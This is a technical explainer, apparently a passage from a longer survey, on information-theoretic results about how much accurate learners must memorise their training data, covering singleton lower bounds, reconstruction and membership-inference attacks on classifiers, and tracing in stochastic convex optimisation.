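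The proof adds up Bob's uncertainty position by position. After the message, the total uncertainty about Alice's string is the sum, over positions, of the uncertainty about each bit given the message and all earlier bits. But the message and the earlier bits are exactly what Bob has when he must predict that bit. If he gets it wrong with probability g, a result called Fano's inequality limits the uncertainty to h(g), where

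h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

is the binary entropy, the uncertainty in bits about an event of probability p. Alice's string covers the bit at least half the time, so an excess error of alpha allows an average g of at most 2 × alpha. Her string has (d + 1)/2 bits on average, including the label, which gives

I(M; S) ≥ (d + 1)/2 × (1 − h(2 alpha)).

For d = 1,000, Alice holds 500.5 bits on average. She must send at least 266 bits if alpha is 0.05, 430 if it is 0.01, and 490 if it is 0.001. The bound falls to zero at alpha = 0.25, the excess error of a learner that ignores its example and always guesses. For long strings, the bound is close to the best possible, because Claude Shannon's theory of lossy compression gives the same rate, 1 − h(2 alpha) bits per random bit, for storing a string with a fraction 2 alpha of its bits wrong.

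Without noise, these bits would hardly count as excess memorisation, because they are true bits of the reference string and so belong to P. Xu and colleagues divide what a model retains about its data into general rules, individual facts that no rule determines, and excess memorisation of the sample. In their scheme, the noiseless bits are facts. With noise, Alice cannot tell which of her bits are wrong, because she has only one copy of the string, so she has to send the wrong bits along with the right ones. An observer who knows the reference string can then identify the flipped bits. That pattern of errors is specific to this one training example and useless for prediction.

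For large n and equal frequencies, Brown and colleagues' theorem requires the model to hold, for each singleton, at least

(d + 1)/2 × [h(r) − h(2e × alpha/(1 − 2r)²)]

bits of excess information, less log₂ N, where e is about 2.72. Suppose that r = 0.1, d = 1,000 and n = N = 500. The noise in an average singleton then amounts to 235 bits, and a learner within 0.1 percentage points of the optimum must hold at least 190 of them. As alpha approaches zero and d grows, the share approaches 100 per cent, so the model must contain whole examples.

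However, the condition on accuracy is strict. At r = 0.1, the expression in brackets is positive only if alpha is below about 1.2 percentage points, and no other noise level raises this limit above 1.4. A learner that ignored its singletons would lose about 6 points. The theorem therefore does not rule out a learner that loses only 1.5 points and memorises no noise.

In a variant of the task, a learner must store far more than a perfect model requires. Each subpopulation uses only two prefix lengths, chosen at random. For d = 1,000, someone who knew both lengths could write down a perfect model in about 22 bits, since it needs only the two positions and the bit that follows each. A learner with one example knows only one of the lengths, and it must store at least 379 bits to come within 1 point of the optimum.

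### Recognising a cluster from one example

The second task is closer to image classification. Each of the N subpopulations is a cluster of d-bit strings, and a string's label is the number of its cluster. For each cluster, each of the d coordinates is fixed with probability rho, at a value chosen by a coin flip. All examples from the cluster share these fixed values, and their other coordinates are set by separate coin flips for each example. The fixed coordinates correspond to the features that all shoebills share, and the others to details such as the light and the reeds.

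The learner cannot tell from a single example which coordinates are fixed, because the values at fixed and free coordinates all came from coin flips. A second example from the same cluster would help, because any coordinate where the two differ must be free. With one example, the learner knows only that a new member of the cluster will agree with it at any given coordinate with probability (1 + rho)/2. If rho is 0.17 and d is 1,000, a new member differs from the training example in about 415 positions, while a string from another cluster differs in about 500. The chance variation in these counts is about 16, so the gap is easy to see. Bob's best strategy is to choose the label of the training example nearest to his point.

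That strategy uses every coordinate, although about 830 of the 1,000 are irrelevant. A learner that knew which coordinates were fixed could store 16 of them for each cluster, with their values. A string from a given wrong cluster matches all 16 with a probability of about 1 in 65,000, so even with 500 clusters the model would be wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. This model would take about 176 bits per cluster instead of 1,000.

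Alice might try to save space by sending only m of the d coordinates of each example. Bob's point agrees with an unrelated string on about m/2 of them, with a standard deviation of √m/2. It agrees with the right string on about rho × m/2 more, which is rho × √m standard deviations. A few standard deviations would be enough if Bob had only one candidate to check, but he must choose among k, and the best wrong match will typically be about √(2 ln k) standard deviations above average. Brown and colleagues set rho² at roughly 2 ln k/d, so the right string barely stands out even when Alice sends all d coordinates.

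Their proof covers every possible message, including ones that do not consist of coordinates. Let J be the number of the right candidate and Z Bob's point. The proof bounds the information that the message and Bob's point together give about J from both sides:

(1 − error) × log₂ k ≤ I(J; M, Z) ≤ (rho²/k) × I(M; S_1).

The left-hand inequality, which omits a small correction, is Fano's again: picking one of k candidates correctly takes log₂ k bits. The right-hand one comes from a strong data processing inequality, a theorem about how quickly information fades through noise. Bob's point is a very noisy copy of one of Alice's strings, and whatever the message reveals about that string, it reveals at most rho² times as much about the copy. Substituting the value of rho² gives

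I(M; S_1) ≥ (1 − error) × kd/(2 ln 2) ≈ 0.72 × (1 − error) × kd.

The requirement reaches a constant fraction of d because the model must choose among k candidates. The answer to a yes-or-no question about a single candidate carries at most one bit, which would give a bound of only about d/(2 ln k) bits per example. Brown and colleagues note that a message of about d/log k bits is enough for that easier question. Choosing among k candidates multiplies the requirement by log₂ k.

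Very little of this information is about the clusters. One example carries rho × d bits about its cluster on average, and rho shrinks towards zero as d grows, so for long strings nearly all the bits in the message are irrelevant. The resulting theorem covers any learner with an excess error of up to 0.1, provided n is large and d is at least n^0.1. It allows far more error than the theorem for next-symbol prediction because singletons matter more here, and a learner that ignored them would lose nearly 37 points.

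This proof cannot give a factor above 0.72, even for a learner with no excess error. Since singletons are 37 per cent of the sample, the proof accounts for at most 27 per cent of the sample's bits. Brown and colleagues conjecture that the true factor is 1, so that a nearly optimal model would have to store its singletons almost completely, as it must in next-symbol prediction. To support this, they prove an equally strong bound for a related problem called Gap-Hamming. Alice and Bb each hold a random string of d bits, and Bob must use a message from Alice to decide whether the strings differ in clearly fewer or clearly more than half of their positions. If Alice's message fitted two very different strings, Bob's string would have a fair chance of being close to one and far from the other, and his answer would be wrong for one of them. Her message must therefore narrow her string down to a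 small group of near neighbours, which takes nearly d bits. But Alice holds only one string in this problem, so the bound does not by itself prove the conjecture for k strings.

### Recovering training examples from real classifiers

Brown and colleagues left efficient recovery of the memorised examples to future work in the conference version of their paper, then added an experiment on the cluster task in the full version of July 2021. They used n = N = 500 and d = 1,000, with rho at about 0.17. In each of 20 trials, they generated new clusters and a new sample and trained two classifiers. One was logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the coordinates for each class, and the other was a neural network with one hidden layer of 1,500 units. They chose the training settings for accuracy on test data before running any attack.

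The attacker could submit inputs to the classifier and see the probability it gave each label, but could not inspect its weights. In each trial, the attacker received the labels of 20 singletons and had to reconstruct the corresponding training examples. One attack starts from a random string and goes through the coordinates in turn, setting each to whichever value makes the target label more probable. The other draws many random strings for each coordinate, checks which value of that coordinate makes the target label more probable in each string, and chooses the majority value.

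| Average over 20 trials | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Error on the training sample | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Error on test points | 36.9% | 38.4% |
| Error on test points from clusters in the sample | 1.3% | 3.4% |
| Error on test points from clusters seen once | 2.7% | 6.0% |
| Bits wrong after the coordinate-by-coordinate attack | 0.0% | 6.0% |
| Bits wrong after the voting attack | 33.1% | 2.3% |

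Random guessing would get half the bits wrong. The better attack made no errors, to the precision reported, on the logistic regression's singletons, and got about 23 of 1,000 bits wrong on the network's. Even if all 23 errors were in free coordinates, the attacker would still have recovered 97 per cent of the irrelevant details.

Almost all of the test error of about 37 per cent is unavoidable. A given cluster is missing from the sample with probability (1 − 1/500)^500, or 36.8 per cent, and because all clusters are equally common, the same share of test points comes from missing clusters. On those points, any learner can only guess among the roughly 184 missing labels. Logistic regression also misclassifies 1.3 per cent of the other 63 per cent of points, which brings its predicted test error to 37.6 per cent. Chance variation in the number of missing clusters can explain why the measured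 error is slightly lower. Logistic regression was within about 1 percentage point of the best possible accuracy, and the network was within about 2.5.

Logistic regression copies examples because each class's weights, like those of a large-margin linear classifier, are a combination of training examples, dominated by the class's own. If a class has only one example, its weights resemble that example, including the irrelevant coordinates. The network memorised examples before this improved its accuracy on new points. After about 750 of its 2,000 training steps, it still mislabelled nearly all new points from clusters with only one training example, but an attacker could already recover almost 90 per cent of the bits of those examples.

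These classifiers stored much more than the lower bound requires. Brown and colleagues chose a rho nearly twice as large as in the hardest version of the task, partly to speed up training, and a larger rho makes clusters easier to recognise. With the experiment's numbers, the inequality above requires only about 240 bits per singleton, of which up to 170 could describe the cluster. The experiment therefore shows that common training methods copy whole examples and that simple attacks can retrieve them, but it does not rule out a classifier that stores less and is equally accurate at this setting.

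Attacks on other networks can fail because the attacker knows too little about the training data. In *No Prior, No Leakage*, Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025) analysed a method that reconstructs training data from a network's weights. Long training pushes certain networks towards weights that satisfy a set of equations involving the training examples, and the attacker searches for examples that solve these equations. They proved that false examples can solve them too. An attacker can often replace one example with two others, on either side of it, and satisfy the equations equally well. If the training data do not span the whole input space, some false solutions lie arbitrarily far from the real examples. In experiments on synthetic data and on CIFAR, a standard set of small photographs, the attack became less accurate as the attacker knew less about the range of the data.

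This result is compatible with the lower bounds because they measure what a model reveals to an observer who knows P exactly. No real attacker knows P that well, but the attacks on the cluster task needed little background knowledge beyond the labels of the singletons.

### Where the bounds apply

Alice can invent the rest of her sample only because the subpopulations are independent. In real data, examples of one species often help a learner classify another. If the same coordinates mattered for shoebills and herons, a learner with many heron photographs could identify those coordinates and discard the rest of the shoebill photograph. The theorems do not establish how often natural images or text allow this, which is an empirical question.

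Feldman and colleagues object that clusters of bit strings with a few fixed coordinates do not resemble the real-valued data that neural networks process. But they give a reason to expect a similar problem in language models. A language model predicts the next token from the preceding text, so it is a classifier with one class per token. It represents similar texts as nearby points, which form clusters, many with only a few training examples. To predict well on new text from such a cluster, the model has to recognise the cluster from those few examples, as Bob does.

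Large language models cannot store their training data on the scale these theorems describe. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) adapts Brown and colleagues' definition to a single trained model. It measures how much further a text can be compressed with the help of the model than with a reference model that represents general knowledge of the distribution. In small language models trained on random sequences, which contain no patterns to learn, the amount stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. If that figure also holds for a model with 8 billion parameters, the model can store about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per token of a 15-trillion-token training set. Such a model can memorise some passages completely, but not a constant fraction of its training data. Either those data contain a much smaller share of unpredictable, one-off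 material than the two tasks do, or the model's accuracy is well below the best that the data would allow.

Finally, Brown and colleagues change the task with the sample size n, choosing the number of subpopulations so that many appear exactly once. If the number of subpopulations instead stays at N while the sample grows from N to 2N examples, the expected share of examples that are the only one from their subpopulation falls from 37 to 14 per cent. With several times N log N examples, there are almost certainly none.

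## How far does more data reduce the need to memorise?

When nearly every subpopulation has several examples in the sample, theorems about singletons apply to almost none of the data. A learner with ten shoebill photographs can average out some accidents of light and background, but it may still have to memorise many of them. In their basic results, Feldman and colleagues calculated how much a learner must memorise when it has n examples from one subpopulation, which they call a cluster. On some tasks the necessary memorisation falls in proportion to 1/n, and on another it falls by a factor of about four with each new example.

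In each task, the learner receives n members of a single cluster and must then decide whether new points belong to it. Half of the new points come from the cluster, and the other half come from a background distribution, which is the average over all possible clusters. The learner knows this distribution in advance and can generate its own negative examples, so only the n members give it new information.

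### How information shrinks

Let X be a new member of the cluster, S the sample and M the model. The model is trained only on S, so any information it contains about X must come through S. The ordinary data processing inequality therefore gives I(M; X) ≤ I(M; S).

If X and S are only loosely related, a strong data processing inequality gives a tighter limit:

I(M; X) ≤ rho × I(M; S).

The contraction constant rho is less than 1. It depends on how X and S are related but not on M, so it applies to every training algorithm.

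Suppose S is a fair coin flip and X is a second flip that matches it 55 per cent of the time. Their correlation is 0.1, and rho is the square of that, 0.01. A model that stores S exactly has 1 bit of information about S but only 0.007 bits about X, which is within the limit of 0.01. Rho is the same for long strings in which each pair of bits is related this way, and it is also the squared correlation for pairs of Gaussian (bell-curve) variables.

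### From contraction to a lower bound

An accurate model must hold some information about X. Suppose it accepts every shoebill picture but also accepts one background picture in five, so that its error is 10 per cent. Anyone who has the model can then narrow down the next shoebill picture to a fifth of the possibilities, which amounts to log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits. No model with the same error can hold noticeably less. (The formula in the paper gives 2.5 bits, which is slightly too high because it assumes that errors are equally common on members and on background points. Only the constant changes.)

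Write b for this minimum. Since information about X reaches the model only through S and shrinks by the factor rho on the way,

b ≤ I(M; X) ≤ rho × I(M; S), and therefore I(M; S) ≥ b/rho.

Some of these bits may describe the cluster itself, which is legitimate learning. The sample is also a noisy reflection of the distribution P, so a second strong inequality holds, with its own constant tau: I(M; P) ≤ tau × I(M; S). Subtracting this part leaves

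I(M; S | P) = I(M; S) − I(M; P) ≥ (1 − tau) × I(M; S) ≥ b × (1 − tau)/rho.

This tau is a contraction constant and is unrelated to Feldman's tau_l, the expected frequency of a subpopulation seen l times.

The bound is high when members of a cluster resemble each other only slightly. In that case, no small set of features identifies a new member, so the model has to combine many weak clues. Extra examples raise rho, and so lower the bound, because a larger sample has more in common with the next member.

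### Replacing the sample with a single variable

Most known contraction constants apply to a pair of individual points, but S contains n points. To handle this, Feldman and colleagues use a "dominating variable", a single random quantity W from which someone who does not know the cluster could generate a sample with the same distribution as S. S is then a processed version of W, so any contraction constant that holds for W also holds for S.

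For Gaussian clusters, W is the rescaled average of the n examples. Given this average, the distribution of the individual examples does not depend on the cluster, so anyone can simulate them.

The Boolean clusters described below have no such exact summary, so the proof uses one noisy copy of the cluster's centre. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this copy is about √n times as strongly correlated with the centre as a single example is. The argument comes from differential privacy. Each bit of an example is like a randomised response about the corresponding bit of the centre, and n weak responses reveal roughly as much as one response with an epsilon √n times as large. The simulated sample is only approximately right, which adds an error term that grows with the number of possible models. The Boolean theorem therefore requires the model file's length to be at most polynomial in d, a mild condition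 that Feldman and colleagues think a better proof could remove.

### Three tasks

In the Gaussian task, each coordinate of an example is lambda times the centre's value plus independent noise. Lambda is C/d^(1/4), where the constant C is large enough for a learner to recognise the cluster from one example. The two contraction constants are

rho = lambda⁴ n/(1 + lambda² (n − 1)) and tau = lambda² n/(1 + lambda² (n − 1)),

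so that (1 − tau)/rho = (1 − lambda²)/(lambda⁴ n), which is of order d/n.

If d = 10,000 and, for simplicity, C = 1, then one example gives a rho of 0.0001, a tau of 0.01 and a ratio of 9,900. With 100 examples, rho is 0.005, tau is 0.5 and the ratio is 99. The real constants reduce these figures. For a learner to achieve 1 per cent error from one example, C must be about 2.2, and the lower bound is then about 2,500 bits, or a quarter of a bit per coordinate.

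The Boolean task is the equivalent for bits. The centre is a random string, and each bit of an example matches the corresponding bit of the centre with probability (1 + lambda)/2, which is 55 per cent if lambda is 0.1. The bound is again about d/n, up to logarithmic factors, as long as n is below a small multiple of √d.

The sparse hypercube task is the cluster task of Brown and colleagues, turned into a yes-or-no question. All members of a cluster share the values of a few fixed coordinates, and the rest are random. With one example, this is the same problem as the Boolean task. A second example rules out about half of the free coordinates, because the two examples differ there, and each further example halves the number again. If one coordinate in 100 is fixed, the fixed ones make up 1 per cent of the remaining candidates after one example, about 2 per cent after two and about 4 per cent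 after three. When that share doubles, the model needs to store only a quarter as many candidates to recognise a new member, because chance variation in the number of matches grows as the square root of the number stored. The bound is therefore of order d/2^(2n).

The table gives the leading terms in bits for d = 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Examples from the cluster | Gaussian | Boolean | Sparse hypercube |
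|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| 2 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 625 |
| 3 | 3,333 | 3,333 | 156 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 | outside the range |
| 50 | 200 | 200 | outside the range |
| 2,000 | 5 | below 1 | outside the range |

The figures for the tasks in the first row differ only because of the constants. Each figure is a total for all n examples, so the share of the sample that the model must keep falls faster than 1/n. Ten Boolean examples contain 100,000 bits, of which the model must keep about 1,000.

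The hypercube column shows the rate of decline but is not a guarantee at this size. The proof subtracts all the information the model could hold about the cluster, roughly 900 bits for d = 10,000. The resulting bound is positive for one example but not for two. At d = 100 million, it would stay positive for up to four examples.

### Algorithms that match the bounds

Simple algorithms come close to all three bounds, so the decline is real and not a weakness of the proofs. For Gaussian clusters, the learner averages its examples, keeps roughly the first d/n coordinates of the average and rounds each to a few bits. Averaging removes noise, so each coordinate gives more information about the next member and fewer are needed. For Boolean clusters, the learner takes a majority vote at each coordinate and again keeps about d/n of the results. For the sparse hypercube, it stores about d/2^(2n) of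 the coordinates on which all its examples agree. It must also store their positions, which adds a factor of log d.

In the Boolean task, the need to memorise almost disappears once n is well above √d log d, because a majority vote then almost certainly recovers the whole centre. The upper bound on the excess is of order d² e^(−n/√d). Ignoring constants, this falls below one bit at about 1,840 examples when d = 10,000. The model may still contain 10,000 bits, but they describe the cluster, and any other large sample from it would have produced the same bits.

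It is not known whether the same happens for Gaussian clusters. The lower bound of d/n for these clusters holds for every n, but Feldman and colleagues know of no algorithm that matches it beyond about √d examples. A majority vote can recover a bit of the centre exactly, whereas an average only approximates a real number and keeps some trace of the sample. Feldman and colleagues also ask whether memorisation declines more slowly than 1/n on some other task.

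Counting excess bits is different from measuring how well an observer can tell who was in the sample. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure* uses the second kind of measure. It pairs each training example with a fresh one and counts the bits the model reveals about which of the two the learner used. If the total grows more slowly than n, an adversary who flags a given share of the training examples must also flag nearly as large a share of the fresh ones. The measure is at most one bit per example, or n bits in total. For Gaussian and Boolean clusters, d/n exceeds n until n reaches √d, so with up to about 100 examples at d = 10,000, the model must hold more information than membership alone could account for.

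Some generative models also stop copying their training data as their training sets grow. Results about one type of model do not limit what other learners could do. For linear generative models, *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* (2026) measures the overlap between a generated sample and the most similar training example, where 1 means a perfect copy. With n training examples and no regularisation, the overlap is about √(2 ln n/n) for large n, or 0.30 for 100 examples and 0.04 for 10,000. For diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* (2026) describes a critical training-set size below which the models copy training images. Somewhat above that size, the images are new but blurred, and they become more realistic as the training set grows further.

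### Many clusters at once

In a realistic sample, some clusters have one example and others have hundreds. Let n again be the size of the whole sample, N the number of clusters and l the number of examples from a given cluster. Feldman and colleagues proved that the single-cluster bounds add up across clusters. Each cluster contributes the bound for l examples, scaled by how far the model beats random guessing on that cluster. Their proof assumes that one example is enough to recognise a cluster with very low error, which in all three tasks requires only a slightly stronger resemblance between members.

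This extends the theory to samples that the singleton theorems do not cover. Suppose there are N = 1,000 equally common clusters and N ln N, or about 6,900, examples. Only about seven of the examples are singletons, so a bound that counts only singletons is almost zero. But most clusters have around seven examples, and each cluster still requires about d/7 bits if the clusters are Gaussian or Boolean. Feldman and colleagues describe the total as nd up to logarithmic factors. Here those factors are (ln N)², or about 48, so the model must hold about 2 per cent of the sample, again ignoring constants. That is still a lot of information, but much less than the nearly complete copies that singletons can require.

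For sparse hypercube clusters, the total would be much smaller. Brown and colleagues note that about log d examples of such a cluster are enough to identify its fixed coordinates with high probability. With d = 10,000 and 20 examples, the chance that any free coordinate still looks fixed is about 2 per cent. The model can then store only the few fixed coordinates.

When the data has a long tail, a larger sample can increase the total amount a model must memorise. In the Zipf case with 50,000 subpopulations, a sample of 50,000 contains about 8,500 singletons. Doubling the sample lowers singletons from 17 to 12 per cent of the sample but raises their number to about 11,700, because many subpopulations appear for the first time. If each subpopulation with l examples requires d/l bits, the total number of bits rises by about 45 per cent. Similarly, a larger set of bird photographs may include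 more photographs of shoebills, which reduces what a model must keep about each one, but it also brings in new rare species.

### When further examples settle the question

Next-symbol prediction has a sharper transition when each subpopulation has only two prefix lengths. A coin flip decides which length each example shows, so a learner with one example must store about d/2 bits on average to be nearly optimal.

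Once the learner has seen both lengths, 2(log₂ d + 1) bits are enough. For d = 10,000, that is about 29 bits instead of about 5,000. The probability that the learner has not seen both lengths is at most 1/d + 1/2^(n−1), where n is the number of examples from this subpopulation. This upper bound is about 50 per cent for two examples and 0.2 per cent for ten.

This task shows how much smaller the model can become, but it is of little use for studying excess memorisation, because without noise the stored bits are information about P.

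### Memory during training

A learning algorithm may need much more memory during training than its final model takes up. The algorithm has to hold the finished model just before releasing it, so a lower bound on the information in the model is also a lower bound on memory. However, a lower bound on memory does not imply one on the information in the model, because the algorithm can discard information before it finishes.

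Learning parity is an extreme example. Each label is determined by whether the number of ones in a hidden set of positions is odd or even. The rule can be described in d bits, and on the order of d examples are enough to find it. But Ran Raz proved in 2018 that a learner that reads each example only once needs either memory of order d² bits or a number of examples exponential in d. The rule is a property of P, so a final model that contains only the rule has no excess memorisation.

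In *Strong Memory Lower Bounds for Learning Natural Models*, Brown and colleagues proved a milder trade-off for a task closer to the sparse hypercube. Each of N subpopulations has at most a few fixed coordinates. After one pass through the data, the learner must distinguish a new member from a random string of d bits. With l examples per subpopulation, it needs about N × d/l bits of working memory, ignoring logarithmic factors. If d is 10,000 and l is 20, that is about 500 bits per subpopulation. When a subpopulation has a single fixed coordinate, the finished classifier needs only about 14 bits to record its position and value.

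The gap arises because the learner can identify the relevant details only late in the pass. Early on, almost any coordinate could be the fixed one, so the learner has to track many candidates. With a longer stream it can test the coordinates in batches, so it needs less memory as l grows. Brown and colleagues' measure of memory excludes information about the distribution, so the learner must hold information about particular examples partway through. The final classifier may contain almost none of this information, but someone who obtained a copy of the learner's memory from the middle of training could still find it.

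They suggest this is one reason developers often train a large network and then shrink it. The usual explanation is that large networks are easier to optimise. They suggest the extra parameters also provide room to store details during training until it becomes clear which are relevant.

Their theorem covers only algorithms that read each example once, whereas developers with limited data usually go through it several times. Brown and colleagues conjecture that similar bounds hold in that case, because fresh examples should be at least as useful as repeated ones, but they did not prove it. *A Unified Approach to Memory-Sample Tradeoffs for Detecting Planted Structures* (2026) applies a measure of information cost designed for algorithms that make several passes to the problem of detecting structure hidden in random data.

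## Must accurate convex optimisation reveal its training examples?

The lower bounds so far come from classification tasks in which the learner has few examples of some subpopulations. An accurate average of long records can reveal whose records went into it, even though estimating an average involves no subpopulations and no single example is the only evidence for anything. Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization*, proved that on tasks of this kind every accurate learner reveals many of its training examples.

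In stochastic convex optimisation, a learner sees n examples from an unknown distribution and chooses a vector theta of d numbers from a convex set, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. The loss f(theta, z) on an example z is a convex function of theta, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. Linear and logistic regression have this form. Theorists also use stochastic convex optimisation as a simple model of deep learning, because gradient descent, the usual way to train networks, works well on convex problems. The excess error alpha is now the expected loss minus the smallest expected loss that any theta in the set achieves.

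### What an average reveals

Suppose a study records d = 10,000 yes-or-no genetic markers for each of n = 100 people. Write each answer as +1/√d or −1/√d, so that every record z is a vector of length 1, and let the loss be

f(theta, z) = ½‖theta‖² − ⟨theta, z⟩.

Here ‖theta‖ is the length of theta, and the inner product ⟨theta, z⟩ is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The best theta is the population mean mu, and any other theta has an excess error of half its squared distance from mu. A learner that publishes the average of its n records has an expected excess error of at most 1/(2n), which is 0.005 for n = 100, however many markers there are.

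An attacker who holds someone's record can take its inner product with the published average. Yueksel (2026), in *An Accuracy–Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information*, calculates the size of this inner product for outsiders and members, assuming that the markers are independent and that each is "yes" for half the population. For an outsider, it is zero on average, with a standard deviation of 1/√(nd), or 0.001. A member's record makes up 1/n of the average and has an inner product of 1 with itself, so it raises the result by 1/n, or 0.01, which is ten standard deviations.

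The attack works because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so each record leaves a separate trace in the average. With 100 markers, an attacker who accepts a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent detects only 9 per cent of members. This rises to 80 per cent with 1,000 markers and practically 100 per cent with 10,000. The excess error is 0.005 in all three cases.

Noise could hide the members, but it would make the solution much less accurate. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every coordinate randomly shifts the attacker's inner products by about 0.01, which is as large as the difference between members and outsiders. It also adds 10,000 × 0.01²/2 = 0.5 to the excess error, a hundred times the original excess error.

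### Counting examples with coin flips

Excess data memorisation is a poor guide to how many people a model exposes, because one record of 10,000 markers can account for up to 10,000 bits. Attias and colleagues therefore count only the bits that reveal membership, at most one per training example. They use the paired measure from the previous section, which Thomas Steinke and Lydia Zakynthinou introduced in 2020 as conditional mutual information (CMI). In each of n pairs, a fair coin decides which example goes into the training sample. If U is the list of coin flips, Z the full set of 2n examples and M the trained model, then

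CMI = I(M; U | Z).

In each pair from the genetic study, the member's inner product is about seven standard deviations higher than the non-member's. An observer can infer nearly every coin flip, so the CMI is close to its maximum of 100 bits.

Attias and colleagues proved that every learner with excess error alpha on all distributions has CMI at least of order 1/alpha² on some distribution. If the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at least as fast as some fixed parabola, the bound is of order 1/alpha. The genetic example is strongly convex because of the term ½‖theta‖². The hard problem for the general case drops that term, leaving the loss −⟨theta, z⟩, and restricts theta to the unit ball, the set of vectors no longer than 1.

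The minimum sample sizes for learning are of the same orders. At alpha = 0.01, ignoring constants, a learner needs about 10,000 examples in general and 100 under strong convexity. A learner that uses no more data than it needs therefore reveals a constant fraction of its sample. With a larger sample, it can train on a random subset of the necessary size, which lowers the fraction exposed without reducing the number of examples exposed.

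Attias and colleagues obtain bounds of the same order for an observer who sees only one pair at a time. This addresses the objection that an observer who holds all 2n candidates and the exact output of a deterministic algorithm has an unfair advantage, because they could work out the coins by trying combinations.

Yueksel showed that the observer does not need the model's parameters either. The difference between the model's losses on the two examples in each pair is enough. At the smallest sufficient sample size, and with d at least of order n, these differences still reveal on the order of n bits on some distribution. Adding noise of standard deviation tau to them leaves about n/(1 + (tau/alpha)²) bits, up to constants. The result covers logistic regression with a penalty on the length of theta. It gives only orders of magnitude, since in one case the constants in the lower and upper bounds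 are 0.0004 and 6.9. Yueksel also shows that, for an accurate learner on these problems, epsilon cannot be arbitrarily small unless delta is at least of order alpha.

### How accuracy leads to tracing

The proof starts from the fact that the output of an accurate learner has to follow the population mean. Consider a single marker, coded +1 or −1, with mean p. Let x_i be its value in the i-th record and g(p) the learner's expected output for this marker. Differentiating with respect to p gives

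g′(p) = E[output × Σ(x_i − p)] / (1 − p²).

The left-hand side is the rate at which the output changes with the mean p, and the right-hand side is proportional to the output's correlation with the training examples. A learner whose output barely changed with p would be wrong for most values of p. An accurate learner's output must therefore change with p, and because the sample is its only source of information about p, its output must correlate with the examples. Such results are called fingerprinting lemmas, after codes that Dan Boneh and James Shaw designed to trace illegal copies of digital data.

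For the strongly convex problem, give each training example the score ⟨theta − mu, z_i − mu⟩. Attias and colleagues show that for some distribution these scores add up to at least about 1/3 on average. The sum of their squares, however, is at most of order alpha. This is because theta − mu has a squared length of at most 2 × alpha, and the training vectors are nearly perpendicular, so by Pythagoras' theorem the squared components along them cannot add up to much more than that. If only k examples had scores other than zero, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality would require

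k ≥ (sum of scores)² / (sum of squared scores),

which is of order 1/alpha. For the published average, each score is about 1/n. The scores therefore sum to 1 and their squares to 1/n, and k is n. In the general problem the scores, suitably scaled, sum to order 1/alpha and their squares to order 1, which gives 1/alpha². That step relies on theta being no longer than 1.

A fresh example is independent of theta, so its score is at most of order 1/√d. The adversary flags every example whose score exceeds a threshold between the two levels. To do this, it needs the model, the example and the population mean. With constant probability it identifies on the order of 1/alpha² training examples, or 1/alpha under strong convexity. The probability that it wrongly flags any of n fresh examples can be made as small as desired if d is large enough. Attias and colleagues require d to be at least of order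 n² log n, and later work reduced this to about n. Like the earlier lower bounds, this result assumes that the learner doesn't know the distribution in advance.

### Between private and optimal accuracy

Private learners cannot be traced reliably, and on these problems they are less accurate than the best non-private ones. This leaves open whether a learner must be traceable when it reaches an accuracy that no private learner can. In *On the Dichotomy Between Privacy and Traceability in ℓp Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Voitovych, Haghifam and colleagues (2025) call a learner traceable on m examples if some test flags at least m of its training examples on average while rarely flagging fresh ones. They measure the size of a vector by its ℓp norm, the p-th root of the sum of |x_i|^p, which is ordinary length when p = 2. Theta must have a norm of at most 1, and the losses at two thetas may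 differ by at most the distance between them in the same norm.

For 1 < p ≤ 2, the best achievable excess error is of order 1/√n without privacy. Under differential privacy with epsilon around 1, it is of order 1/√n + √d/n, ignoring logarithmic factors. Voitovych and colleagues proved that, on some problems, every learner whose excess error alpha is smaller than about √d/n by a logarithmic factor is traceable on the order of 1/alpha² examples. If n = 10,000 and d = 1,000,000, then, ignoring constants and logarithms, a private learner can reach an excess error of 0.1 and a non-private one can reach 0.01. A learner at 0.02 is traceable on about 2,500 examples, and one at 0.01 on a constant fraction of the sample. On these problems, any learner that beats the private ones by more than the logarithmic factor must therefore expose some of its training examples.

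At p = 1, learning requires on the order of log d/alpha² examples. Voitovych and colleagues can trace that many, but only for learners that beat the private rate by an additional factor of d^0.01. They also give an ℓ1 problem that needs equally many examples and exposes none of them, so needing many examples is not enough to force a learner to reveal them. In this problem, the learner has to find the one coordinate with mean alpha, while all the others have mean zero. With enough data, the natural learner outputs only that coordinate. For d = 10,000 there are only 20,000 possible outputs, counting signs, so the output holds about 14 bits.

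For p above 2, the hard problems have sparse data, in which most coordinates of each example are zero. Each coordinate is nonzero in fewer examples, so the learner has to retain more from each one. Below an excess error of about (d/n²)^(1/p), again ignoring logarithms, every learner has on the order of 1/alpha^p traceable examples, which matches the number needed for learning. Voitovych and colleagues also proved that in high dimension no private learner with epsilon around 1 can achieve an error below this threshold. It is an open problem whether a private learner can reach the threshold. If none can, some learners might be neither private nor traceable to this extent.

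Classification can differ from convex optimisation. A threshold rule, for example, labels a number by whether it exceeds a cut-off. No differentially private algorithm can learn such rules over an infinite range, but for some accurate learners, no test can trace more than a small fraction of a large training sample.

### From tracing to reconstruction

A tracing adversary is given the record it tests. Levi and Dagan (2026), in *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners*, asked when the adversary could produce the training records itself. In their basic construction, the adversary draws a long list of candidates, and the training data are then drawn at random from that list. The adversary applies the tracing test to every candidate and outputs those it flags. For n = 100 and a failure probability of around 1 per cent, the list has a million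 entries, and the test's false-alarm rate must be around one in a hundred million. A more elaborate version divides an exponentially large set of possible records into a manageable number of categories and tests one candidate from each.

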